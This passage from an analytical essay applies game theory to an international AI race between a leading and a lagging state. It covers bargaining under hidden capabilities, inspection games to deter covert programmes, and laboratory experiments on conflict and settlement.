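Such bluffs can backfire. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts how Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the United States would give way. Instead, the US Air Force, which believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, pressed to move faster. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

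How far the leader will gamble on a low offer depends on what it loses by refusal:

| Assumption | Confidence in weakness that justifies the low offer |
|---|---|
| Linear utility, as above | 47% |
| A catastrophe also costs each state 0.5 | 60% |
| A catastrophe also costs each state 1 | 68% |
| Square-root utility, no added cost | 88% |

A more severe catastrophe makes the race worse but doesn't change what the leader saves by offering less. Risk aversion has a larger effect. With square-root utility, the weak laggard would settle for 6% and the strong one for 18%, so the leader gives up little by making a generous offer, while a refusal exposes it to the full risk of the race.

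### What no procedure can guarantee

The leader might do better with several rounds of talks, or with a mediator. Theorists use the *revelation principle* to find out what any procedure could achieve. According to this principle, any outcome of a negotiation could also be produced by a simpler procedure in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. If no such procedure guarantees a deal, then no negotiation does.

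In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite used this method to prove a famous result about a buyer and a seller. Each knows what an object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more. If trade is voluntary and no outsider adds money, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever trade would benefit both. For example, if each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter.

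Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, adapt the method to war and change two assumptions. First, war is always costly, so both states know that some settlement would be better for them than fighting, whereas the buyer and seller may have nothing to gain from trading. Second, no court can enforce a bargain between states, so either side can walk away at any point, even after learning something from the other's offer. The running example matches the first assumption only when the delivery factor is high. If each government privately doubts whether the project is worth more than the race, the states are closer to Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller.

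Fey and Ramsay show that secret strength can make it impossible to guarantee peace. Weak states can always imitate strong ones, so a procedure that never leads to war has to give every type terms that would satisfy the strongest. In the example, the laggard must get 42% whether it is strong or weak, which leaves the leader with 0.52. If the leader is more than 87.5% sure that the laggard is weak, it expects more than 0.52 from racing and will not agree. The leader's belief therefore has three ranges:

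| Leader's belief that the laggard is weak | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 47% | The leader offers 42%, and both types accept |
| 47% to 87.5% | The leader offers 24%, although both sides would accept 42% from a mediator |
| Above 87.5% | No procedure can guarantee a deal |

Fey and Ramsay point out that a third country or an international organisation could make the guarantee work by paying a subsidy. Here, a subsidy of less than 0.02 would be enough for a leader that would otherwise race to accept the 42% share.

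Agreement is harder when both sides have secrets. Fey and Ramsay's condition compares the cost of war with the combined optimism of the strongest types. Suppose that each state might have an excellent programme, and that a state with one expects to win 60% of the time against a rival it can't observe. Racing is then worth 0.46 to each such state, or 0.92 in total. The project is worth only 0.90, so no split can give two such states as much as they expect from racing. If a catastrophe reduced each state's payoff by a further 0.2, racing would be worth 0.84 in total and the project 0.86. Both states would then accept an equal split, whatever the strength of their programmes.

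Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, find that when only one side has a secret, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, like the one in the example, can reproduce the outcome of almost any negotiation. The stronger types fight, and the weaker types all settle on the same terms, because any type with a worse deal would copy a type with a better one. The other side therefore learns no more from longer talks than from an ultimatum. Fey and Kenkel also examined past crises and found no significant link between ultimatums and war, as their theory predicts if governments choose their bargaining procedures well.

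Their result assumes that bargaining does not change what each side would get from fighting. This is doubtful for AI, because the leading side can keep developing its systems during negotiations. The result also covers only claims that nobody can check, so it may not hold when a side can offer verifiable evidence.

### Strength, resolve and hidden breakthroughs

A state's *resolve* is its willingness to bear the costs of a conflict. Fey and Ramsay illustrate the difference between resolve and strength with two cases. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office knew the military balance fairly well but didn't know how far Hitler would go. In 1973 Egypt and Syria were sure Israel would defend itself, but they didn't know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

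Secret resolve is an easier problem than secret capabilities. If both sides know the odds of victory, they can divide the prize in proportion to those odds, and each avoids the cost of fighting, whatever that cost is. Suppose everyone knows that the laggard has a 30% chance of winning the race, but each government hides what racing would cost it and how much it fears a catastrophe. Even if racing cost them nothing, the laggard would accept as little as 27% of the project and the leader as little as 62%. A mediator who knew neither government's secrets could therefore propose 30% for the laggard and 70% for the leader, and both would accept.

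However, such a deal cannot reward resolve. Fey and Ramsay prove that more resolute states expect to do better than others only in negotiations that carry some risk of war. A government that wants its resolve rewarded therefore has a reason to avoid a procedure that rules out war. A leader that makes the offer itself may also risk offering less than 30%.

A hidden breakthrough is harder to deal with because a state can secretly choose to pursue one. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) attributes most large and rapid shifts in power to deliberate military investment. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If they cannot, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present them with a fait accompli. A rival that knows this may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

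A much simpler game with invented numbers shows how often such an attack could be a mistake. A secret programme costs a state 0.04 and, if nobody stops it, shifts 0.16 of the prize from its rival to itself. An attack costs each side 0.05 and cancels the shift. The rival sees nothing before it decides. If it never attacked, the state would always build. If it always attacked, the state would never build, and the attacks would be pointless. In equilibrium both are therefore unpredictable:

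- The state builds 31% of the time, at which point the rival loses as much on average by waiting as by attacking.
- The rival attacks 75% of the time, which leaves the builder an average gain of 0.04, exactly what the programme costs.

About 69% of the attacks hit a state that has built nothing. If attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by only 0.02, the state builds 12.5% of the time, and 88% of attacks are mistakes. Easier attacks deter more secret programmes, but a larger share of them hit states that have built nothing. If the rival could see whether the state was building, the state would not build and the rival would not attack.

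Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the United States justified by weapons programmes that its inspectors never found. Suspicion can also drive a country to race against an opponent that is barely competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute some of the risk-taking in the Manhattan Project to American uncertainty about the German bomb programme. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

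Uncertainty about how power will shift can make war less likely. Most models of preventive war assume that states foresee these shifts. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate them from past and present capabilities, and war is less common than the standard models predict. A government that is unsure whether its rival will pull ahead has less reason to fight now, because the danger may never arrive. This reason to wait is weaker if the government suspects that its rival has already made the breakthrough.

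### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

The bargaining models suggest that states should know as much about each other as possible. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams can't make a deal. They only decide how careful to be, and a team that discovers a close rival becomes less careful. In the bargaining models, states can make a deal, but not knowing each other's capabilities keeps them from reaching one.

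Emery-Xu and colleagues show that even without bargaining, the effect of knowledge depends on how much luck the race involves. They keep Armstrong's scores, which are capability minus safety, but the higher score no longer wins for certain. Instead, a lead in score raises the chance of winning along the same S-shaped curve as in Roussel and colleagues' game, with the *decisiveness* of the race, m, in place of 1/σ. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the model approaches Armstrong's. (Roussel and colleagues' values for σ of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to an m of 10 and 5.)

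States are still safest when they know nothing about capabilities, even their own, but that is hardly realistic. It is more useful to compare states that know only their own capability with states that also know each other's. With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. When m is 6, a state with a capability lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time.

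The main danger comes from close rivals when capabilities are public, and from weak states gambling to catch up when capabilities are private. Luck matters more to the close rivals. If it plays a large part, cutting corners gains them little and both quickly become more careful, while a moderate amount of luck changes the behaviour of weak states much less. The difference in risk between public and private capabilities can be small. With the same values, Armstrong's formulas put the risk at about 49% in both cases when the slightest lead decides the race.

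Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four historical cases by the gap between the competitors and by what they knew:

| Gap to a capable leader | Capabilities secret | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Lower risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | Higher risk: the space race |
| Large | Higher risk: the missile race of the 1950s | Lower risk: the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and the Americans hurried their own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear bombs and provoked no such response. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. South Africa is also an odd example of a close contest, because the superpowers were trying to stop its programme rather than overtake it.

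They recommend openness early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, but consider it more dangerous near the end. In 2023 they warned against hype about language models because experts still thought human-level AI was decades away. If governments now expect rapid and predictable progress, disclosure between close rivals is more worrying under the same model. Roussel and colleagues likewise conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a pause easier to sustain, but they haven't modelled it.

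Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information has a different effect when agreements are possible. In the running example, a leader that is 60% sure the laggard is weak makes the low offer, so the states race 40% of the time and the average risk of catastrophe is 14%. Suppose that disclosure would allow a deal, which carries a 10% risk, but that if the talks still failed, the better-informed rivals would run a race with a 30% risk. Disclosure would then lower the average risk only if the talks succeeded more than 80% of the time.

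### Proving strength without giving it away

A strong laggard might prove itself with a *costly signal*, an action that a weak one would find too expensive to copy. In the example, it has no reason to do so if the leader makes a final offer, because that offer leaves it with 0.38, the same as racing. If a deal instead divides the 0.14 surplus equally, a strong laggard gets 0.45 when the leader recognises it, a gain of 0.07 over racing. A weak one gets 0.29 if it is honest and 0.45 if it passes for strong, a gain of 0.16. The signal must therefore reduce a strong laggard's payoff by less than 0.07 and a weak one's by more than 0.16. Spending money alone would not work, because it costs both the same. Training an impressive model might work, if a weak programme would need far more money and chips to do it.

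Even free talk can carry some information. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, finds that a larger demand makes a state look more resolute when both sides share the benefits of avoiding conflict, but not when one side makes an ultimatum. A weak laggard that expects only 0.22 from an ultimatum has nothing to lose by bluffing, while one that expects 0.29 has something to lose. But with the equal division above, it would still bluff unless the leader refused high demands at least 70% of the time, so in this example a high demand is credible only when it is risky to make.

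States may also doubt each other's goals. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising one is hostile. A hostile state can pretend to cooperate until it is strong. Limited containment, short of war, makes this pretence less rewarding, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. This can prevent war even when the shift in power is large, but it also causes some friction between states whose aims are compatible.

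Demonstrations are more convincing than signals because a weak programme may be unable to stage them. Once strong laggards can prove their strength, the leader can assume that a laggard that doesn't do so is weak. But a demonstration can also reveal the method behind the laggard's advantage. If the leader copies the method and the laggard's chance of winning falls back to 30%, the leader needs to offer only 24%. Stolen knowledge can speed up a programme substantially. Soviet spying probably brought forward the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, according to an estimate that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite.

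A demonstration may also invite an attack, by convincing a rival that time is short or revealing where the important machines are. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists concealing AI facilities and reassuring rivals through transparency among the ways to avert an attack. A state can't fully do both. It might reveal what its systems can do while hiding where they run, but a worried rival would want to know their location too.

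An outside evaluator could examine the laggard's systems and report only whether the programme is strong or weak. The report need not be very reliable. If the leader begins 60% sure that the programme is weak, a verdict of "strong" will lead it to offer 42%, provided that the evaluator is right more than 63% of the time. At about that accuracy, the chance of a race falls from 40% to 15%, and at 90% accuracy it falls to 4%. Accurate measurement matters even more for a deal like the exchange of discoveries proposed by Stafford and Trager, which can fail if the gap between the states is even slightly too small or too large.

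An evaluator would have difficulty getting access. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contribute to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argue that military and civilian AI are so closely entangled that monitoring would have to reach into a state's military and economic secrets. An evaluator who has seen those secrets becomes a target for spies. The laggard also has a reason to inflate its test results, for example by borrowing computing power or presenting somebody else's model as its own.

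A mediator who only talks to both sides has no such access, and a weak laggard will tell the mediator that it is strong. The mediator can still help by proposing terms that do not depend on what the laggard says, such as the 42% share that both types would accept. But the leader has to give up making its own offer, and Fey and Kenkel find that a state free to choose the procedure would choose an ultimatum or something equivalent. At 60% confidence, the leader expects 0.56 from its own low offer and 0.52 from the mediator's proposal. It would accept mediation only if someone made up the 0.04 difference, or if refusing reduced its payoff by at least that much.

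## Secret parallel programmes and inspection

After two states agree on how to divide the benefits, either can join the project, collect its share and keep building AI in secret. Such a *covert programme* is tempting because the member keeps its share if the programme fails and may take the whole prize if it succeeds. Inspection can deter cheating, but only if it is likely enough to uncover the programme and if expulsion from the project would leave the member worse off.

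### How much detection deters cheating

Suppose the laggard's share is worth 0.3, which is a third of a joint project that both states trust completely. A covert programme would win the whole prize with probability 0.2 and otherwise leave the share intact. If nobody detects it, cheating is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, which is 0.14 more than honesty. If the leader detects it in time, the laggard loses its share and gets only its fallback, meaning whatever it can expect after expulsion. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection reaches

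gain from undetected cheating / (gain from undetected cheating + loss on detection),

where the loss on detection is the share minus the fallback. These illustrative numbers give:

- If a detected cheat gets nothing: 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.30) = 32%
- If it returns to a race worth 0.22: 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.08) = 64%
- If the fallback is worth as much as the share, the loss is zero and no detection rate deters, since even a laggard that is certain to be found out loses nothing by trying.

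The 32% figure is optimistic because an expelled state can normally go back to racing. The other members would have to impose a further penalty to lower this fallback. If they cut off trade worth 0.10 to the laggard, a threat included in Forethought's plan, the fallback is 0.12 and the threshold is 44%.

Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises that rewards work best when they are ongoing but conditional on good behaviour. The formula supports this. If the laggard has already received half its share and can keep it, expulsion leaves it with 0.15 plus a race worth 0.22, a total of 0.37, compared with 0.30 if it stays. Sharing benefits early protects the laggard against a leader that breaks its promise, but it also removes the penalty for cheating.

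A larger share gives the laggard more to lose and less to gain:

| Value of the share | Detection needed if a cheat gets nothing | Detection needed if it returns to the race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | Would not join |
| 0.3 | 32% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 26% |

A larger share for the laggard can therefore replace some inspection, but not all of it. The leader expects 0.54 from the race and the project is worth 0.90, so the leader will offer the laggard at most 0.36. Even at that share, the chance of detection must be at least 48% if a cheat returns to the race.

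The leader can cheat too, and a generous offer to the laggard leaves the leader with less to lose by cheating. If each state's secret programme would win with probability 0.2, a detection rate of at least 61% is needed to deter both. At 61%, the deal that deters both is worth about 0.31 to the laggard and 0.59 to the leader.

Risk aversion makes cheating much easier to deter. With square-root utility, a guaranteed 30% of the prize provides 55% of the utility of the whole prize, so the laggard would risk a lot for a small gain by cheating. The thresholds fall from 32% and 64% to 14% and 22%.

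All these figures refer to detection before the covert programme succeeds. Inspectors have more chances to detect a programme that takes two years than one that takes six months. For a 64% overall chance of detection, they need a 4% chance per month for the two-year programme and 16% for the six-month one.

### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

So far the detection rate has been a fixed number, but inspectors choose how often to look. Inspection games model this choice. The field began with the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and now also covers auditing and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002).

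In the simplest version, the leader decides whether to inspect while the laggard decides whether to cheat. Suppose an inspection costs the leader 0.02 and always finds a covert programme, after which both states return to the race. Without an inspection, the leader has a 20% chance of losing everything to a cheat. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first:

| | Laggard complies | Laggard cheats |
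|---|---|---|
| Leader inspects | 0.58, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.22 |
| Leader does not inspect | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.48, 0.44 |

As in the earlier game of secret arming and attack, both states randomise, because the leader would not inspect a laggard that always complied, and a laggard that was never inspected would cheat. The leader inspects 64% of the time and the laggard cheats a third of the time. Each state's rate makes the other state's two options equally good.

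Each state's behaviour depends on the other's payoffs, so a harsher penalty for detected cheating reduces inspections but not cheating. If a laggard caught cheating got nothing instead of 0.22, the leader would inspect only 32% of the time, and the laggard would still cheat a third of the time. Halving the cost of an inspection would cut cheating from a third to a sixth.

The leader can do better by announcing its inspection rate in advance and sticking to it, which is called *inspector leadership*. If it commits to inspecting slightly more than 64% of the time, the laggard prefers to comply. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.56 to about 0.587, and the laggard's stays at 0.30. But once the laggard complies, the leader is tempted to skip inspections to save money. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, suggests deciding when to inspect with a roulette wheel or another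 random device whose probabilities the other side can verify. A joint inspectorate with its own budget would also be less tempted than a government to skip inspections.

### A few inspections over many months

Arms control agreements often limit the number of inspections. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) analysed how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections over a fixed period or series of events, such as tremors that might be underground nuclear tests. Von Stengel solved a general version, in which the inspected state can see each inspection and so knows how many are left.

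The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The member can cheat once, and gains 1 if it succeeds, loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it complies throughout. The table shows what it expects from its choice in the first period:

| | Member complies at first | Member cheats at first |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector uses the inspection | 1 | −1 |
| Inspector saves it | 0 | 1 |

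The top left entry is 1 because the inspector has no inspection left for the second period, so the member can cheat safely. The bottom left entry is 0 because the member knows that an inspection is coming and complies. If the inspector inspects in the first period with probability p, complying in that period gives the member an expected payoff of p, and cheating gives it 1 − 2p. These are equal when p is one third. By a similar calculation, the member cheats in the first period with probability one third. Its expected gain is one third, so a single inspection does not deter it.

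The member cheats without being caught four times in nine. The inspector can reduce this by committing to inspect in the first period with a probability just above one third. The member then complies as long as the inspection remains unused, and cheats only if the inspector has already used it, which happens about one time in three.

Von Stengel's formula gives the results for twelve monthly periods, with the same payoffs:

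| Inspections a year | Member's expected gain from the game | Chance of an inspection in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.10 | 45% |

Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while Washington asked for seven. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. The difference between three and seven is large in Dresher's kind of game, but Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations.

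Unless the inspector can check every month, the member always gains something in this game, because it can wait until the inspections run out. If the member could not tell which months the inspector had checked, six randomly timed checks would reduce its expected gain to zero. Remote monitoring might hide the checks, since a member notices a visit but may not know when somebody examines records.

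Von Stengel also allows the member to cheat several times, with a different reward for each success. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, the last of which provides enough for a bomb. The inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, if the penalty is proportional to the next reward. This would help inspectors of AI projects, who would rarely know how far a covert programme had progressed. However, the result assumes that an inspection never misses a violation.

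### False alarms

Real inspectors miss some violations and raise false alarms about innocent activity. Avenhaus and his co-authors treat inspection as an extension of statistical testing, where catching more violations usually means accusing more innocent parties.

False alarms weaken deterrence by making honesty less rewarding. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest laggard 10% of the time, and every accusation sends both states back to the race. Honesty is then worth 0.292 instead of 0.30, and the detection rate needed for deterrence rises from 64% to 67%. These changes are small, but the agreement would also collapse one time in ten even though the laggard was honest, which is more damaging. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) notes that both sides want to avoid this outcome.

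Alarms are also hard to interpret. If the leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the laggard is cheating, and inspectors have the error rates above, 57% of alarms are false. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) model an inspector who announces procedures in advance and whose inspections can raise false alarms. They conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party complies. Every alarm is then false, but the inspector still has to act on alarms because compliance depends on the inspected party expecting it to do so.

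Requiring a second test before expelling a member reduces wrongful expulsions. Suppose each test detects 80% of covert programmes and wrongly accuses 10% of honest members. If the partners expel a member only when two independent tests both accuse it, they detect 64% of covert programmes, which is just enough to deter the laggard, and wrongly expel 1% of honest members. The second test takes time, though, and a covert programme may finish while inspectors arrange it.

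### What a joint project changes

Membership can make a covert programme more dangerous. A state that works on the best AI in the world learns methods it can use at home, so its covert programme becomes more likely to win:

| Chance that the covert programme wins | Detection needed if a cheat gets nothing | Detection needed if it returns to the race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 64% |
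| 0.3 | 41% | 72% |

The same knowledge also improves the laggard's fallback. If membership raises its chance in a later race from 30% to 40%, expulsion leaves it with 0.30, which is what its share is worth, so no detection rate deters it. The partners would have to increase its share over time or agree on penalties that grow with what the laggard has learned.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) similarly concludes that the faster and more reliably a state could arm, the more closely others must watch it. For example, a secret bomb programme would be more likely to succeed quickly in a state that is proficient in nuclear technology. A joint AI project would deliberately make its members more proficient in AI.

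However, the project gives members ways of watching each other that outside inspectors lack. If a country's best researchers work alongside foreign colleagues every day, those colleagues may notice when several of them leave. If most of its advanced chips sit in shared data centres, it has fewer left for a secret effort, which makes the effort less likely to win and more likely to be detected. If inspectors would find a covert programme 40% of the time, and staff and computing records would independently reveal it 40% of the time, the overall chance of detection is 64%.

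Whether membership does more good than harm depends on what the members share. Joint data centres that both states can watch help them detect secret programmes, and neither state learns much from them. States learn a great deal more from full access to training methods. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory, which gives each country its own version of the base model, would help with detection but also teach each country a great deal.

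### When inspection reveals too much

States often refuse inspection even though better inspection can make agreements possible. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model in which one state might arm in secret, and another might respond by attacking or by arming too. The first state decides how much monitoring to allow. More monitoring helps the second state detect cheating, but may also show it where the first state is weak.

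An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. Under the *transparency requirement*, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. Under the *security requirement*, it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the security requirement allows.

The running example can show the conflict. Suppose the leader gets 0.60 from the joint project, but could break the deal and attack the laggard's AI facilities at a cost of 0.10. A successful attack would remove the laggard from the race. The leader prefers this to the project if its chance of success is above 67%. Without inspections that chance is 30%, and every improvement in detection also reveals something about the targets:

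| Rise in the attack's chance of success for each 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter the laggard | Most detection the laggard can safely allow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 64% | 100% |
| 5 points | 64% | 73% |
| 8 points | 64% | 46% |

In the last row no agreement is possible, but a harsher penalty could change that. If a cheat who was caught got nothing, 32% detection would be enough, and that is below the safe limit of 46%.

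Coe and Vaynman also prove that without this trade-off some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because a state could open itself completely to inspection and its rival would be no worse off than with no deal. In the detection formula, this is the case where the share is worth more than the fallback, so some detection rate below 100% is always enough.

The historical evidence comes from three settings. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, inspections never reassured the United States. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed the weakness of its forces, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The powers could agree to limit large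 warships because spies could count them without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

These cases are good evidence that governments worry about exposure, but weaker evidence of how often that worry decides the outcome, because Coe and Vaynman chose the three settings themselves. The arms races in those settings do, though, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

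### Is AI too entangled to inspect?

Because military and civilian AI are so entangled, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where the trade-off is especially severe. An inspector can check a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but checking a general-purpose AI model might require access to its algorithms, training data and details of how the armed forces use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest instead that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to carry distinguishing marks, such as special hardware or a verifiable digital watermark.

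Katzke and Futerman accept this argument for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary civilian AI and to play no part in the economy until it is finished. States could also reduce what inspectors learn by keeping the machines that train frontier models separate from those that run military systems. They add that governments should be willing to let some secrets leak because the danger is so great.

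This second view is somewhat persuasive for a joint project, because the members only need to establish that nobody is building a rival to the shared system, not inspect every use of AI. But a state hiding such a rival might well put it in a military or intelligence facility, where Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous to the host.

Better technology does not automatically ease the problem, because tools such as small satellites and AI can improve both monitoring and espionage (*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, 2021). Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the remaining uncertainty leads its rival to demand more, and the new demands increase the fear. His remedy, which he calls *filterability*, is to give inspectors only the fact they need, such as whether a training run exceeded an agreed size, and to let the inspected state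 check what they collected and kept. This would move an agreement from the last row of the table above towards the first. Researchers have shown they can limit disclosure in six narrow tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

### How visible is a large covert project?

Most recent assessments agree that a very large AI project is hard to hide completely. Daley, writing in August 2026, calls a frontier training run "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs many chips, a lot of power and close coordination. It can also produce evidence before the model is ready. But he considers monitoring computing resources only "moderately transparent", because a visible data centre may be doing permitted research, commercial work or something secret. Katzke and Futerman go further and think a superintelligence project would probably be impossible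 to keep secret because of its scale.

Vaynman and Volpe (2025) expect breakthroughs towards AGI to be fairly visible because companies lead the work and have commercial reasons to publicise it. But they warn that this open commercial activity could serve as cover for military programmes. Outsiders would then know that a country was making progress in AI without knowing what its government was doing with it.

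The model requires a probability of detection, which Daley does not give. If we read "moderately transparent" as a 50% chance of detection, a share worth 0.17 is enough to deter the laggard when a detected cheat gets nothing. If a detected cheat returns to the race instead, the share must be worth 0.35, just below the 0.36 that the leader could accept. But at 50%, no division deters both states from cheating if both can return to the race when caught.

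The timing of detection matters as much as the detection rate. Daley points out that detection after a state has trained and copied a model provides information but no warning. He therefore wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase gradually. A national intelligence agency that eventually discovers 90% of covert programmes, but most of them after they finish, deters less than one that discovers 64% before they finish.

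Detection may also become harder during the life of an agreement. Daley defends monitoring training runs in the near term, but not permanently, because more efficient methods can produce the same capability with less computing power. If the chance of detection fell from 64% to 40%, the laggard's share would have to rise from 0.30 to 0.40 to deter it from running a secret programme. The leader would then get 0.50 from the project, less than the 0.54 it expects from a race.

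## Testing the models against experiments, exercises and history

The running example shows what follows from certain assumptions about how states choose, but not whether anyone really chooses that way. Laboratory experiments can fix the odds and payoffs exactly and count how often people fight, but the participants are usually students playing for a few dollars. Policy exercises put experienced people in a realistic crisis, though they change many things at once. Historical cases involve real states and real stakes, but nobody can rerun them with a different offer.

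### When the future makes people fight

Models of preventive war predict that patience makes war more likely when power is about to shift. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested this with Fearon's model of a declining state. Pairs of students divided one dollar per round. Student A proposed a division, and student B accepted or refused it. A refusal cost each student 20 cents and led to a lottery, whose winner took that dollar and all later ones. B's chance of winning the lottery fell from 70% in the first round to 30% in later rounds, so B was the declining side. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 30% in some sessions and 70% in others, and this probability served as the discount factor.

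The model implies the following values for B, in dollars, if both students play perfectly after the first round:

| Chance of another round | B refuses the first offer | B accepts the whole first dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 70% | 2.13 | 1.56 |

At 30%, B should accept any first offer of at least 73 cents. At 70%, no offer is large enough, because by accepting, B would give up its best chance of winning a longer series of dollars.

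Each condition had 36 students, who played everyone else in their session twice. The second time, when they knew the game, B refused 63% of first offers at the higher probability of continuing and 51% at the lower. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. Among offers of at least half the dollar, the gap was wider (61% against 45%) and less likely to arise by chance.

The prediction was therefore right about the direction of the effect but wrong about the refusal rates, since B should have refused every offer in one condition and none in the other. Some of the error came from the proposers. At the lower chance of continuing, they offered 63 cents on average, ten cents less than B needed, so many of the refusals made sense. Their average offer had been 56 cents in the first game, so they were learning, but they had eleven games to practice in, and a government bargaining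 with a declining rival will not.

In McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, neither side is in decline. The two players are equals, and in each round they compete for 100 points and pay 30 points each for arms. If both settle, they split the prize and keep 20 each. If either chooses conflict, a fair lottery eliminates one of them for good. The conflict destroys 30 points of the first prize, but the winner takes every later prize whole and no longer needs arms. Conflict pays when the chance of another round exceeds one third. The experiment had 72 subjects at a Californian university:

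| Chance of another round | Value of settling | Value of conflict | Players who chose conflict | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Both players must agree to settle, so settlement becomes rare long before everyone wants to fight. The model predicts the jump in the second row. The third row fits the model less well, because players hardly reacted when the advantage of conflict grew from 15 points to 75. Risk aversion could explain why a third of players still preferred to settle, but not why 27% chose conflict in the first row, where it was both riskier and worse on average.

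Dal Bó (2005) used the same three probabilities in a prisoner's dilemma and found the reverse, that people cooperated more when they expected to meet again. Other experiments of that kind found weaker effects. Palfrey and Rosenthal, whom Tingley quotes, found that repeated play raised cooperation, "but not by much". In a prisoner's dilemma, the injured player is still there next round and can retaliate, whereas McBride and Skaperdas's game removes the loser. Which experiment resembles an AI race depends on whether the winner can disarm the loser, which Fearon and the advocates of racing disagree about.

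In the experiment, the computer applied a first-round settlement to every later round, so each player could have a guaranteed half of the prize, with a delivery factor of 1. Most players turned it down when the game was likely to continue, because arms consumed 30 of each player's 50 points. If neither player had needed arms, settling would have been worth 15 points more than conflict, whatever the chance of another round. A guaranteed share may therefore do little for two states that keep paying for an arms race alongside it.

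*The Costs of Conflict* builds on the same set-up and argues that a higher future cost of fighting can make people less willing to start, which would support Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence. It also cites work by Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013) on side payments, in which one party pays the other to keep the peace. These payments are the closest this literature comes to a transfer from leader to laggard. In their experiments, side payments left the players better off overall even when the bargain was not binding, though binding payments helped more. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) also reports experiments on non-binding ways to resolve a conflict, which a dissatisfied party can ignore.

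### People in an AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also helped design the model of near and distant prizes, ran an experiment in which people played an AI race game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment and repeats the game with language models.

Two players act as rival companies. In each round, safe development moves a company one step forward, while unsafe development moves it one and a half steps and earns more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averages nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, but the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the fraction of the winner's rounds that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser keeps its small earnings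 from each round and doesn't risk a setback.

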